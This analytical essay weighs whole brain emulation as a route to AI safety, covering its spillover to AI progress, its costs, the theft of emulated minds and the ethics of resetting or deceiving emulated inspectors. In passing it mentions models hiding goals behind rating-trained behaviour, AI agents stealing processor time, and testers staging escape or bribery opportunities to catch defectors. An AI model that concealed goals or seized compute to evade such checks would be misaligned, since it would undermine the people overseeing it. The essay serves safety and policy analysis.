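Byrnes expects the same map to reveal little about the cortex. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it in detail. If the cortex uses the same algorithm throughout, mapping another hundred cubic millimetres will mostly show more of the same. A map of one moment also can't show how the cortex changes as it learns.

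Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which may change a model's outward behaviour without changing its hidden goals. Byrnes says he played some part in creating the paper, so it is not independent support for his view.

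The essay opposing emulation research says it is not mainly about wiring maps, but its author doubts they would help alignment much. To make a superintelligence safe, researchers need to know what keeps a mind's values stable as it learns and changes itself. The author thinks research that avoids the workings of intelligence probably can't answer this. Byrnes replies that we hand the world to each new generation without having solved that problem for them. The author answers that children already have human values because they are human, and we can't assume the same of an AI.

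They also disagree about whether funders can tell good projects from bad. Many people have promised a large gain in safety for a small increase in AI capabilities, and both sides think the results have been bad. The essay compares funders to buyers at a used-car lot that probably contains a bargain none of them can identify. Byrnes accepts that researchers often sincerely mistake capabilities work for safety work, but wants each proposal judged on its merits.

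The spillover also depends on the imaging method. Light-based methods for living brains reach only the outer millimetres, so they would show the cortex and miss most of the circuits that interest Byrnes. Sectioning a dead brain has no such limit, so to keep the spillover small, researchers could map the deep structures and leave most of the cortex untraced.

### Would better probes favour emulation?

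Eth accepts that most research toward emulation also helps neuromorphic AI, but makes an exception for nanoscale neural probes. These devices, not yet invented, could record activity inside and between neurons throughout a living brain. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's computation happens inside cells. Neurons use around ten common signalling chemicals and 200 less common ones, and researchers cannot observe them acting in dead tissue. Neuromorphic AI could probably be built without such detail.

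However, the probes would also make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive before de novo AI. Eth replies that this matters less than their effect on whether emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI, because those two draw on the same science and would probably arrive close together. For example, suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2062. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by two years and emulation by five, emulation arrives a year before neuromorphic AI. If de novo AI was going to arrive in 2045, it would still come before neuromorphic AI.

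The argument holds only if emulation would arrive soon after neuromorphic AI, but the gap could easily be decades. Developers of neuromorphic AI can stop studying the brain once they find a useful principle, while an emulation project has to go on to model every part of the brain and then scan a person's brain.

The probes would also record synapses as they change, which could give an emulation project the missing rules of plasticity. The same recordings would be the most useful data neuroscience could give AI developers looking for the cortex's learning algorithm. Eth calls the probes a "safeguard technology", but they could be among the most dangerous tools in the field if the essay opposing emulation research is right about partial results.

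Eth also doubts that trying to slow risky research would work. The attempt could cause a backlash, and if only cautious scientists stopped, careless ones would do the work instead. This is a fair objection to asking for voluntary restraint, but a weaker reason to give the research extra money.

### How much would $100 million speed up AI?

The sceptical 2026 essay on the AI transition is the only source to put a number on the spillover. Suppose AGI is *A* years away and neuroscience accounts for a fraction *F* of AI progress. An investment *I* buys a share *I*/(*S* × *A*) of the relevant neuroscience done in that time, where *S* is annual spending. It therefore brings AGI forward by

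*F* × *A* × *I*/(*S* × *A*) = *F* × *I*/*S* years.

The number of years until AGI cancels out.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (*F*) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of annual spending (*I*/*S*) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The low values for *F* are based partly on the history of deep learning. The essay lists 20 major innovations in the field and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It finds a weak influence on five and none on the other 13, including the transformer. Ideas have often moved from AI to neuroscience instead. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from predicted rewards, came from psychology and mathematics in 1988, and neuroscientists found nearly a decade later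 that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way.

The essay that opposes emulation research accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience, but argues that this is because neuroscientists haven't yet understood enough for AI researchers to borrow. A project close to a true emulation would produce that understanding, so the past record might be a poor guide to how much it would speed up AI.

The sceptical essay uses a hypothetical 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight and speeds up AI by five years. If relevant neuroscience spending is $1 billion to $2 billion a year, $100 million is 0.5% to 1% of a decade's total. Its share of the risk is therefore a 0.1% to 0.2% chance of losing five years, or an average loss of two to four days. Anyone who thinks those five years could decide whether humanity survives may still consider that a serious risk.

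More importantly, $100 million wouldn't build an emulation. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions. The next table extends the central estimate to larger budgets and adds a column for the case where each dollar of emulation research helps AI ten times as much as a dollar of ordinary neuroscience.

| Spending before AGI | Same value to AI as ordinary neuroscience | Ten times the value |
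|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.8 days | 8 days |
| $1 billion | 8 days | 77 days |
| $30 billion | 230 days | 6.3 years |

The bottom row is probably too high, because later spending would tend to repeat earlier discoveries. Even so, it explains much of the apparent conflict between the two essays, since one is about a modest grant to a small field and the other is about a programme that comes close to success.

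### The disagreements that matter most

Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about whether the cortex has a way of learning that AI lacks and could use, and about how long governments could hold AI back.

| | AI development continues | Governments halt it for decades |
|---|---|---|
| **The cortex has something AI lacks** | AGI probably arrives before either emulation or most of the spillover | Emulation could succeed, but its partial results could end the halt |
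| **It doesn't** | The spillover is negligible | The research is fairly safe, and emulated people are useful mainly because others trust them |

Byrnes thinks AI-related basic research is extremely unlikely to stop everywhere, so it makes sense to accept a little acceleration in return for progress on alignment. The essay opposing emulation research argues that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably. Using deliberately rough numbers, it rejects shortening a 30-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years.

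A long halt would also undermine the one-day estimate, which assumes that companies keep spending $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research. By the sceptical essay's higher estimate, relevant neuroscience now receives about $3 billion a year, around 2% of the total for both fields. If a ban cut AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, as Scher guesses for research into better algorithms, neuroscience's share would rise to between 17% and 67%. Brain laboratories could then become the main legal source of ideas for AI, even if they produced no more of them than before.

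The moratorium's inspectors would therefore have to decide which brain research to allow. A rule that permitted wiring maps but restricted models of plasticity would block most of the spillover, but it would also block emulation.

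## Who would control emulated people, and what would be owed to them?

Whoever owned the computers would control the emulated people running on them. At first, this would be a few governments and large companies, because each emulated person would need thousands of chips. Ordinary criminals could do little with a stolen copy, but the emulated people would depend completely on the computers' owners. Most plans for using them against superintelligence involve deceiving, resetting or deleting them. If they are persons, much of this would wrong them, and treating them well would mean giving up much of what makes them useful.

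### Stealing computers and stealing people

An emulated population can grow only as fast as it gets hardware. Copies that have to rent their chips can't multiply beyond what they can pay for. But if they can break into other people's computers, they can use the stolen chips to run more copies, who then steal more chips. Ten copies that doubled in number every month would become about 41,000 in a year.

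*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to upset the balance of power between states if that time is easy to steal.

On current estimates, thieves would struggle to steal enough processor time to run an emulated person. One person needs about 20,000 H100 chips, which together rent for $40,000 an hour, and their owner would notice the loss. A gang with secret access to 1,000 chips could not run even a heavily pruned brain, which needs 12,500 just to store its synapses. If distillation ever made it possible to run a person on one chip, the same gang could run a thousand people.

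Attackers can now also use AI systems to find unknown security holes. Defenders can use the same systems, but users remain exposed until they install the repair. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists an overall advantage for attackers as a characteristic of cyberspace. Eckersley and Sandberg's rule still makes sense, but it now applies to AI first. If processor time is easy to steal, AI agents can steal it long before any emulated hacker exists, and they need far less of it than an emulation would.

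A thief could also steal the emulated person. Copying a record of someone's synapses, about two petabytes, would take 19 days over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, compared with 13 minutes for a one-terabyte language model. The slow transfer gives defenders time to notice, although an insider could carry the same data out on about 70 large hard drives. The thief would then need a data centre to run the copy, so the most likely thieves are governments and big companies.

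Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an emulated person might torture millions of copies of that person into slavery, and that the torture would leave no physical evidence. Emulated people might therefore refuse to travel as data, or insist on artificial bodies whose skulls destroy their contents if opened. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, most emulated people fear mind theft for these reasons and because it would expose their secrets.

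Theft would also be a serious problem for a treaty inspectorate. A government that stole an inspector's saved state could try lies on a copy, restarting it after each attempt, until the copy believed one. If each lie had a 1% chance of working, this would take about 100 attempts, which at half an hour each would cost $2 million in total. The lie would probably also work on the real inspector, who starts every shift from the same file.

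### Would emulation be safer sooner?

Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had similarly argued that because computers keep improving while politicians hold uploading back, a delayed transition is more sudden and gives the first people to upload a bigger advantage over everyone else.

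The table shows how many people 1% of the world's AI chips could run if each person continued to need 20,000 H100s. It starts from the estimate of 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The stock triples each year in the second row and doubles every two years in the third.

| Emulation arrives at the end of | World stock of H100-equivalents | Emulated people on 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 million | 30 |
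| 2028 | 540 million | 270 |
| 2048 | 120 billion | About 60,000 |

A long moratorium would therefore make emulation arrive more abruptly, unless it also limited the number of chips. This complicates any plan to hold AI back for decades while scientists learn to emulate people.

An early arrival might also be sudden. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated many possible histories of the technology, and emulation tended to arrive earlier in those where it needed less detail. A less detailed emulation also needs fewer chips, so more people could run on the same hardware.

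Emulation is also unlikely to arrive soon without AGI, and AGI would change the world far more than 270 emulated people would. A gradual start for emulation would then offer little protection.

Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude, less confidently, that emulation may be safer if researchers scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More people would then be emulated at the start, and presumably no single person's copies would dominate. Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if researchers could more easily get legal permission to dissect their brains. But at several billion dollars per scan, nobody is likely to build a large library of scans in advance.

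Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on security. If operators can secure the computers, publishing the technology makes it safer, perhaps because no single owner can keep a monopoly. If the computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who steals a cluster will know what to run on it. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively thought good security was possible, so they favoured open science and open-source software.

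This recommendation is the hardest to defend now, because AI developers could also use published models of human cortex. It still makes sense to publish the program that runs a joint team of emulated inspectors, because rival governments would want to examine it. Its developers could do this without releasing the brain's learning rules or anyone's scan.

### Who would go first, and who would keep the file?

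Feygin and colleagues advise against choosing the first upload by popular election, and want the volunteer to be a competent researcher as well. They compare the volunteer to the people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project, who could not later withdraw their sequences from the public database. The project tried to keep its donors anonymous, but the first emulated person could not be anonymous. Opponents of artificial life might threaten the volunteer before the scan, or the volunteer's family after the scan had killed the original. Regulators might also forbid anyone to switch the emulation off, even if it regretted volunteering.

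Hanson expected being first to be hugely valuable. If scanning a brain costs much more than copying the result, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads could fill almost every job. At today's running costs, though, the first owner would have perhaps 30 emulated people and no way to run them at a profit. The owner would mainly gain a head start, because new copies keep the training of the emulation they are made from. Two years of experience would carry over to thousands of workers when hardware became cheap.

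The military advantage is also uncertain. Feygin and colleagues expect emulated soldiers to make wars bloodier and more secretive. Hanson saw no clear military effect beyond cheaper labour and the general danger of sudden change, because a soldier with a recent backup risks only a body and a few memories. But emulated soldiers would not be cheap labour at $40,000 an hour.

Somebody also has to keep each emulated person's saved file. A company would have commercial reasons to run extra copies, and a government could run them in secret. Emulated people who kept their own files could run copies of themselves whenever they found hardware. Several custodians could encrypt the file and divide the key among themselves, so that none of them could start a copy alone. But whoever runs the file must first decrypt it, and could keep a decrypted copy.

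Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulated people depends mainly on designing good institutions, and that several competing institutions would probably do it better than a central authority. Competition would protect an emulated person who could leave a bad host. But leaving would be hard early on, because very few hosts would have 20,000 spare chips and the person would need the current host's permission to move.

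A single regulated project, which some supporters favour for safety, would make emulated people less safe, because those it mistreated would have nowhere else to go.

### Wages, copies and the loss of values

Hanson's economic model begins with an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on its wages. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *c* the hourly cost of hardware and *m* the least that a copy would accept for itself. Copying is worthwhile whenever

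*w* > *c* + *m*.

The copy can even start out owing money for its own hardware, as long as its wages will cover the loan. Each new copy increases the supply of lawyers and pushes *w* down, until *w* equals *c* + *m*. Even if most uploads refuse to take part, a few willing ones are enough to lower wages for the whole profession. A large share of contract lawyers could then be copies of the one person willing to work for the lowest wage.

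After that, *m* falls too. Lenders prefer uploads who will accept hard or short lives, because they are most likely to repay. Wages stop falling when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making, or when any further cut would make the copies too unproductive to cover their expenses. Hanson added that investors might try to change people's values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, restarting the person from the same state after each failure. He did not recommend this and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

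Hanson does not think this future is a disaster. He expects total wealth to rise, so biological people who own shares could stop working and still get richer, and governments could tax uploads to compensate anyone who lost out. He also argues that the poor copies would have chosen their situation, much as parents give up leisure to have children. But a copy inherits that choice from the person it was copied from, and the pressure on *m* favours people who choose badly for themselves.

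Current costs are far from what this model assumes. An hour of emulated thought costs at least $8,000, while a skilled professional earns about $200 an hour. If computing costs halved every two years, emulated thought would fall to the professional's rate after about 11 years for emulations running at five times human speed, and after 15 at human speed.

Hanson also assumed in *The Age of Em* that AI research would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. With the AI of 2026, cheap software would push wages for many jobs below what emulated workers need to live on. Hanson's crowded labour market is therefore likely only if a ban removes existing AI from the workplace as well as stopping its improvement.

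Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries about what competition might do to the people who survive it. An upload population could double within days. If it doubled every five days, it would grow a millionfold in 100 days, and a welfare system that promised every copy an income would go bankrupt. If copying were unrestricted, average income would fall to around subsistence, and minds that spent resources on anything except work would be at a disadvantage.

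Bostrom describes two possible results. In one, uploads save money by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, talking and eventually decision-making. The efficient systems that remain may not be conscious, so a rich and technologically advanced society could contain no one who benefits from it. In the other, the workers are still conscious, but they do repetitive work without pause, and friendship, humour and art have disappeared.

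Some displays that look wasteful persist under evolution because they signal real qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that such signaling would preserve much of what people enjoy. Copies don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could certify a worker's abilities more efficiently than a song or a party could show them.

It is less clear whether such workers would suffer. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns readers not to imagine how they would feel if they worked constantly and never saw their families again. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of the book, selection could favour people who enjoy work, and happiness might make them more productive. Emulated workers would also escape injury. They might be like slaves who enjoy being slaves, which many people would still find objectionable.

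In 2004, Bostrom proposed a singleton that would control which kinds of mind could multiply. This would probably work, but it requires the concentration of power that makes permanent totalitarianism possible. It is also unnecessary while hardware is scarce, because a million emulated people would need 20 billion H100s.

Selection could begin much earlier, inside a safety project. Testers who kept only the copies most willing to accept deletion would be selecting people who care little about their own survival. If Hanson is right that values are tangled together, some of those people may care less about other people's survival too.

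### Does the volunteer survive?

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg compares a fatal brain scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Even if the emulation works perfectly, it may not be the same person as the volunteer.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives the main argument for pessimism. Suppose Dave's brain was scanned and emulated without harming him. Dave would still be in his body, and the emulation would seem to be someone else who shared his memories. If the emulation isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see why killing the original would turn it into Dave. An optimist can reply that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so the emulation becomes Dave only if the original is gone. But then Dave's survival depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before having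 a fatal scan.

Asking an emulation whether the original person survived won't settle the question. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for later revival, pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would remain enthusiastic either way.

Chalmers is more confident that the emulation would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and they keep saying they are conscious. If the finished electronic brain has no experience, either consciousness vanished when one tiny part was replaced, or it faded while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would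 remain throughout.

The argument assumes that the parts are perfect copies, so it gives less reason to think an emulation is conscious if engineers have simplified its neurons and deleted weak synapses. Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious. Chalmers replies that nobody knows of a relevant difference between neurons and silicon, and that how neurons produce experience is just as mysterious as how silicon could.

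### Failed emulations

The first attempts at emulation may produce people with brain damage. Sandberg thinks their makers would have a duty to care for them and might have no right to switch them off. Pausing them would be far cheaper than running them, but Sandberg is unsure whether it would be acceptable to store a damaged person while researchers tried to make a better version.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger raised a similar objection to conscious software in general. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he compared creating it to deliberately engineering infants with mental disabilities for research. An ethics committee would immediately reject such research, but early conscious machines might have comparable deficits, and nobody on the committee would represent them.

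Animal experiments would come first, and they raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. For example, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, researchers should assume it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail.

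Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, or models without pain systems. These would suit many experiments, but not tests of the emulation method itself. A project that left pain out of its emulated mice wouldn't find out whether it had modelled pain correctly until it emulated a human.

### Safety measures that wrong people

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) give the clearest account of the conflict between safety and good treatment in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine that governments ban more advanced AI after a series of catastrophes in the 2030s. Emulation remains legal, and by 2080 a company has created Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company spends millions of subjective years making her coherent and obedient. Engineers fake her escape to see what she will do, then erase her memory and adjust her brain whenever they dislike the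 result. They also make her fear reflecting on her own values. By the time she goes on sale, her copies have undergone some ten billion subjective years of tests.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company wrongs Emma. Nearly all apply to methods proposed for emulated guards and researchers.

| Method | Possible wrong |
|---|---|
| Creating a person mainly to use them | Wrongful creation |
| Deleting a guard after each shift | Destruction |
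| Staging chances to take a bribe or seize power | Deception, surveillance |
| Editing the minds of copies that fail | Brainwashing, suffering |
| Keeping copies inside a sealed program | Confinement |
| Preventing them from improving themselves | Stunting |
| Giving them no pay, choice of employer or vote | Exploitation, disenfranchisement |

Emma's story is deliberately extreme. Running ten million subjective years in two calendar years, at five times human speed, would take a million copies and 20 billion H100s. But a realistic programme would still be large. Testing 300 emulations for one subjective year at each of twenty enhancement steps would total 6,000 subjective years of life under suspicion. If a hundred treaty inspectors were restarted every eight hours, there would be about 110,000 deletions a year.

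Even if emulated people probably have no moral status, the chance that they do still matters. Bradley and Saad think a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's is enough to require a justification, and that it would be unreasonable to put the chance any lower. If each of the inspectors' deletions has a 1% chance of being as bad as killing a person, the expected toll is equivalent to about 1,100 deaths a year.

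Giving the copies lives pleasant enough to outweigh the harm wouldn't entitle a project to harm them, just as a pay rise doesn't entitle an employer to punch someone. Kindness to one copy also does nothing for another that the project has already deleted. Bradley and Saad argue that backups don't solve the problem either, because they reduce the risk of wrongful destruction by creating more people, and somebody still has to decide what eventually happens to those people.

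Advocates of delay can make a stronger lesser-evil argument than Emma's makers could. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million living people on average, while the inspectors' deletions would total about 2.2 million over 20 years. Even if every deletion were a death, the guards would save far more lives than would be lost.

Bradley and Saad distrust this kind of reasoning because people have often used it to excuse atrocities against outsiders. In a race it is also self-fulfilling, since each developer mistreats its emulations for fear that a rival will do so first. As for the emulated inspectors, humans could do most of the same work without being deleted, so using emulations is the lesser evil only if it makes the world safer than using human inspectors would.

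Replacing emulated guards with AI monitors would probably reduce the moral risk, because the evidence for moral status is much stronger for a faithful copy of a human brain than for an AI. It might not eliminate the risk, since Bradley and Saad extend their argument to advanced AI systems that show plausible signs of consciousness.

### If they are persons, and if they are not

Advocates of emulation face a dilemma. Emulated people seem trustworthy because they are so much like us, but that similarity would also make it wrong to treat them as tools. If they are not persons, treating them as tools would not wrong them, but the reason for trusting them may no longer hold.

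If emulations are not persons, whether they can be trusted as guards depends on why they are not persons. A copy too crude to have a mind is also too crude to have inherited the volunteer's conscience. But if consciousness needs living cells, an accurate emulation could feel nothing and still act on the volunteer's scruples, because its behaviour depends on how its parts affect one another, and those effects would be the same as in the volunteer's brain. Such a guard would be as trustworthy as a conscious one, and nobody would suffer.

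If the emulated guards were unconscious, that would be convenient for the people running the inspectorate, but they could never confirm it. An unconscious guard would still say it was conscious, for the same reasons the volunteer did. A government would be risking thousands of lives on a theory of consciousness that it had an obvious interest in believing.

Mistreating emulated people would also be a safety problem, whether or not they are conscious. A faithful copy of a decent person will react to betrayal as that person would, and may stop cooperating. Resets can erase a grievance, but only if every copy forgets it. Hanson similarly argued from history that treating emulated people as property would be especially unwise, because slaves and segregated groups rebel more often than people who live and trade with everyone else.

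### What consent and law could settle

A copied volunteer has one advantage over Emma, which is that the volunteer can agree to the scan, the job and the resets beforehand, and every copy will remember agreeing. Nobody could ask for Emma's permission because she did not exist when the company began shaping her. The volunteer could also consent to some deception, as patients do when they join a drug trial without knowing whether they will get the drug.

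If the first human emulation is a generic mind built from many brains, as Schons expects, this advantage disappears. Thousands of donors may have agreed to let researchers use their scans, but none of them can consent on behalf of the new person.

Consent has limits even for a single volunteer. Nobody can describe all the risks in advance, and people who agree to medical research can normally change their minds, as an emulated guard might do seven hours into a shift. The volunteer's consent also can't settle whether resetting a copy kills a distinct person. Some supporters of emulation believe that each copy becomes a distinct person as soon as it branches off, which would mean the volunteer has agreed to somebody else's death. Others regard a reset as only what Sandberg calls a partial death.

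The law could require operators to store each emulated inspector at the end of a shift, which would be less harmful than deleting them. If each file recorded every synapse, storing a hundred inspectors this way would add about 220 exabytes a year, more than 1% of the world's storage in 2025. Recording only the synapses that had changed would take far less. Stored inspectors could at least be woken later, although somebody would have to pay for the hardware to run them.

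Lawmakers could also settle many practical questions, even if the answers were somewhat arbitrary. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage binds every copy, how to stop people from copying themselves to gain extra votes, and whether an inactive backup owns anything. Hanson suggested holding all copies responsible for one another's crimes and letting them insure against the fines. Large families of copies could elect representatives to the legislature.

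Rights would be harder to reconcile with safety. A Gizmodo article lists seven rights that its writer proposed in 2010 for conscious emulations, including rights to refuse shutdown and experiments, read one's own source code, copy oneself and keep one's thoughts private. The article also mentions Sandberg's idea of a right to run in real time, so that an emulated person could take part in ordinary society. An unlimited right to copy oneself would allow the population explosion that worries Bostrom, and a right to private thoughts would prevent testers from observing how a guard decides.

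A country's laws would not protect a copy that had reached another country. Inspectors could look for unregistered data centres, but a host could mistreat an emulated person inside a registered one without leaving visible evidence.

A researcher could have most of these rights and still do the job. The project could pay them, give them rest and a veto over copying, and store them instead of deleting them, though they would then be extremely expensive to employ. A guard with the same rights could refuse a reset, hide their thoughts and resign, so their employers would have little more reason to trust them than to trust a human inspector.

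## Is emulation worth funding now, compared with other ways to gain time?

A large emulation programme would currently be a poor way to gain time. The most detailed estimate is that spending $100 million before AGI would reduce the risk of extinction by about three in a million, and the research could outweigh that benefit by speeding up AI slightly. Making a moratorium more stable would do more good, and would help even if emulation never works. Preserving the brains of dying people avoids most of emulation's problems, but it won't make many people more patient unless far more of them can get it and expect it to work.

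### What $100 million would buy

The estimate comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which assumes that emulation matters only if governments halt AI development once AGI exists and let the AGI work on brains. Emulation would then take about a year, and earlier spending could shorten that only slightly. The slowest step is working out how neurons change with experience, which needs tools close to AGI. Most earlier work would be obsolete by then, and even a finished map of a mouse brain would help only if it happened to record the right molecules.

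| AGI arrives in | Other emulation spending before then | Share paid by an extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The essay uses 0.3 months, or about nine days. Those nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. Let *h* be the moratorium's rate of collapse per month, *T* the months emulation takes, and Δ the months saved. The chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

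*h* × Δ × e^(−*hT*).

Funding is unlikely to make a difference if the moratorium is very stable, because emulated people arrive in time anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it collapses long before they are ready. The chance that funding makes a difference is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*), or 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

| Collapse rate per month | Average life of the moratorium | Chance that nine days make the difference |
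|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 33 years | 0.07% |
| 1% | 8 years | 0.27% |
| 8.3% | 1 year | 0.92% |
| 25% | 4 months | 0.37% |

The real rate probably won't be the most favourable one, so the essay lowers 0.9% to 0.3%. It then guesses a 10% chance that emulated people would be useful at all, and a 10% chance that politics would permit the moratorium if they were. Together these give a 1% chance of a world in which emulation matters. In that world, the essay supposes that getting emulated people before the moratorium collapses lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which it calls generous. The result is

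0.3% × 1% × 10% = 0.0003%, or three in a million.

Funders often count such gains in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The $100 million buys 0.03 basis points, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. With 8.2 billion people alive, that $100 million would save about 25,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of most health spending.

However, the sum leaves out the 0.8 days by which a $100 million grant would bring AGI forward. The essay treats this harm as negligible, but the benefit is tiny too. The grant does net harm if each extra year before AGI would lower the risk by more than 0.14 percentage points. The last column below gives this break-even figure for three sizes of grant.

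| Investment | Months saved | Risk reduction (basis points) | Reduction per $1 billion | Value of a year's delay that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.7 percentage points |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.14 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 percentage points |

Most people who want to delay superintelligence think a year of delay would lower the risk by much more than 0.14 percentage points. For example, if the risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, a year of delay lowers it by two points, and the harm from losing 0.8 days is about 15 times the grant's benefit. The essay's author thinks neuroscience most probably contributes nothing to AI progress, in which case there is no harm to subtract from that benefit. Even then, the essay concludes only that $10 million might be worth spending and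 that $1 billion would not be.

### Changing the assumptions

Revising *h* could raise the result at most threefold, from 0.3% to 0.9%. The two 10% guesses matter more. Raising both to 30% multiplies the result by nine, to 2.7 basis points per billion dollars, and lowering both to 3% reduces it to about 0.03. Little evidence favors any of these numbers over the others.

The value of early spending also depends on when a moratorium begins. If governments freeze AI at its 2026 level and emulation takes 22 years, early spending is more useful because no AGI would make the work obsolete. According to the essay, $1 billion is 10 to 50 times what the field now spends in a year, so $100 million equals one to five years of current work. The table uses the low end because such a small field can't use a sudden increase efficiently.

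| | The essay's case | AI frozen at its 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build an emulation (*T*) | 12 months | 22 years |
| Time saved by $100 million (Δ) | 0.3 months | 1 year |
| Chance that the saving makes the difference | 0.3% | 1.6%, if *h* is 3% a year |
| Chance of a world in which emulation matters | 1% | 1% |
| Risk at stake | 10 points | 10 points |
| Reduction per $1 billion | 0.3 basis points | 1.6 basis points |

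This result is five times better, but it holds only if nobody else funds emulation. If governments later spent $30 billion on it, an early $100 million would be a third of 1% of the total and might save less than a month. The result would then fall to about 0.1 basis points per billion dollars.

Some supporters of uploading argue that the field should grow now so that trained researchers are ready when a pause begins. This argument is strongest if the pause is short or fragile, since a long one would leave time to train people after it started. It supports small grants for training and planning more than a large laboratory programme.

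Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, offers a different reason to invest. It argues that if companies spend between $100 billion and $1 trillion on a single computing cluster and still don't reach AGI, further scaling is unlikely to be worth the cost, and progress may depend on insights from the human brain. Emulation research would therefore be a hedge for the next decade. That might suit an investor, but it is a bad hedge for somebody who wants to delay superintelligence, because if AI has stalled for lack of an insight from the brain, emulation researchers are among the people most likely to supply it.

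In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours rates emulation as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. It is reasonably confident that research on how to govern the technology could be important but isn't sure that accelerating the technology would be good. It thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. The second condition now fails unless something stops AI. Governance research doesn't depend on that condition, and legal work on questions such as who may hold an emulated person's saved file doesn't teach AI developers about the cortex.

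### A moratorium, or smarter people?

MIRI (2024) thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In a footnote, it said that Yudkowsky and Soares would rather see people enhance human intelligence, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans. MIRI itself prioritized international cooperation to halt AI.

One commenter asked why MIRI didn't work on uploading. Another replied that uploading was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably a few years away, so it was better to pause AI and attach a moral stigma to building it. The first commenter also ranked a pause above uploading, but wanted to pursue both. At the time, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave uploading a 1% chance of arriving before AGI.

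Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) explain their interest in enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people at present levels of intelligence can't reliably tell a real solution to alignment from one that merely convinces them, though they don't think the problem is unsolvable. By this reasoning, an unenhanced emulation of a good researcher would help very little, because it would make the same mistakes faster. They now seem to prefer a biological method, which Bostrom describes as a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses".

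Biological enhancement would be slow. A critic commenting on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* discusses a horizon of 40 to 50 years, which a determined effort might shorten by ten, and objects that this is no use if AGI arrives within 15. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* defends reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to influence children's genes, by arguing that nobody should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years, because AI still needs far more examples than people do and is worse at inventing good new concepts. That may be true, but a 20% chance that AGI takes longer than 15 years is not enough to justify relying on a method that takes 40. In practice, biological enhancement needs a moratorium, as emulation does.

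| Plan | Wait before it helps | Chance that a ban lasts, at 3% collapse risk a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation built by AGI | 2 years | 94% | 96% |
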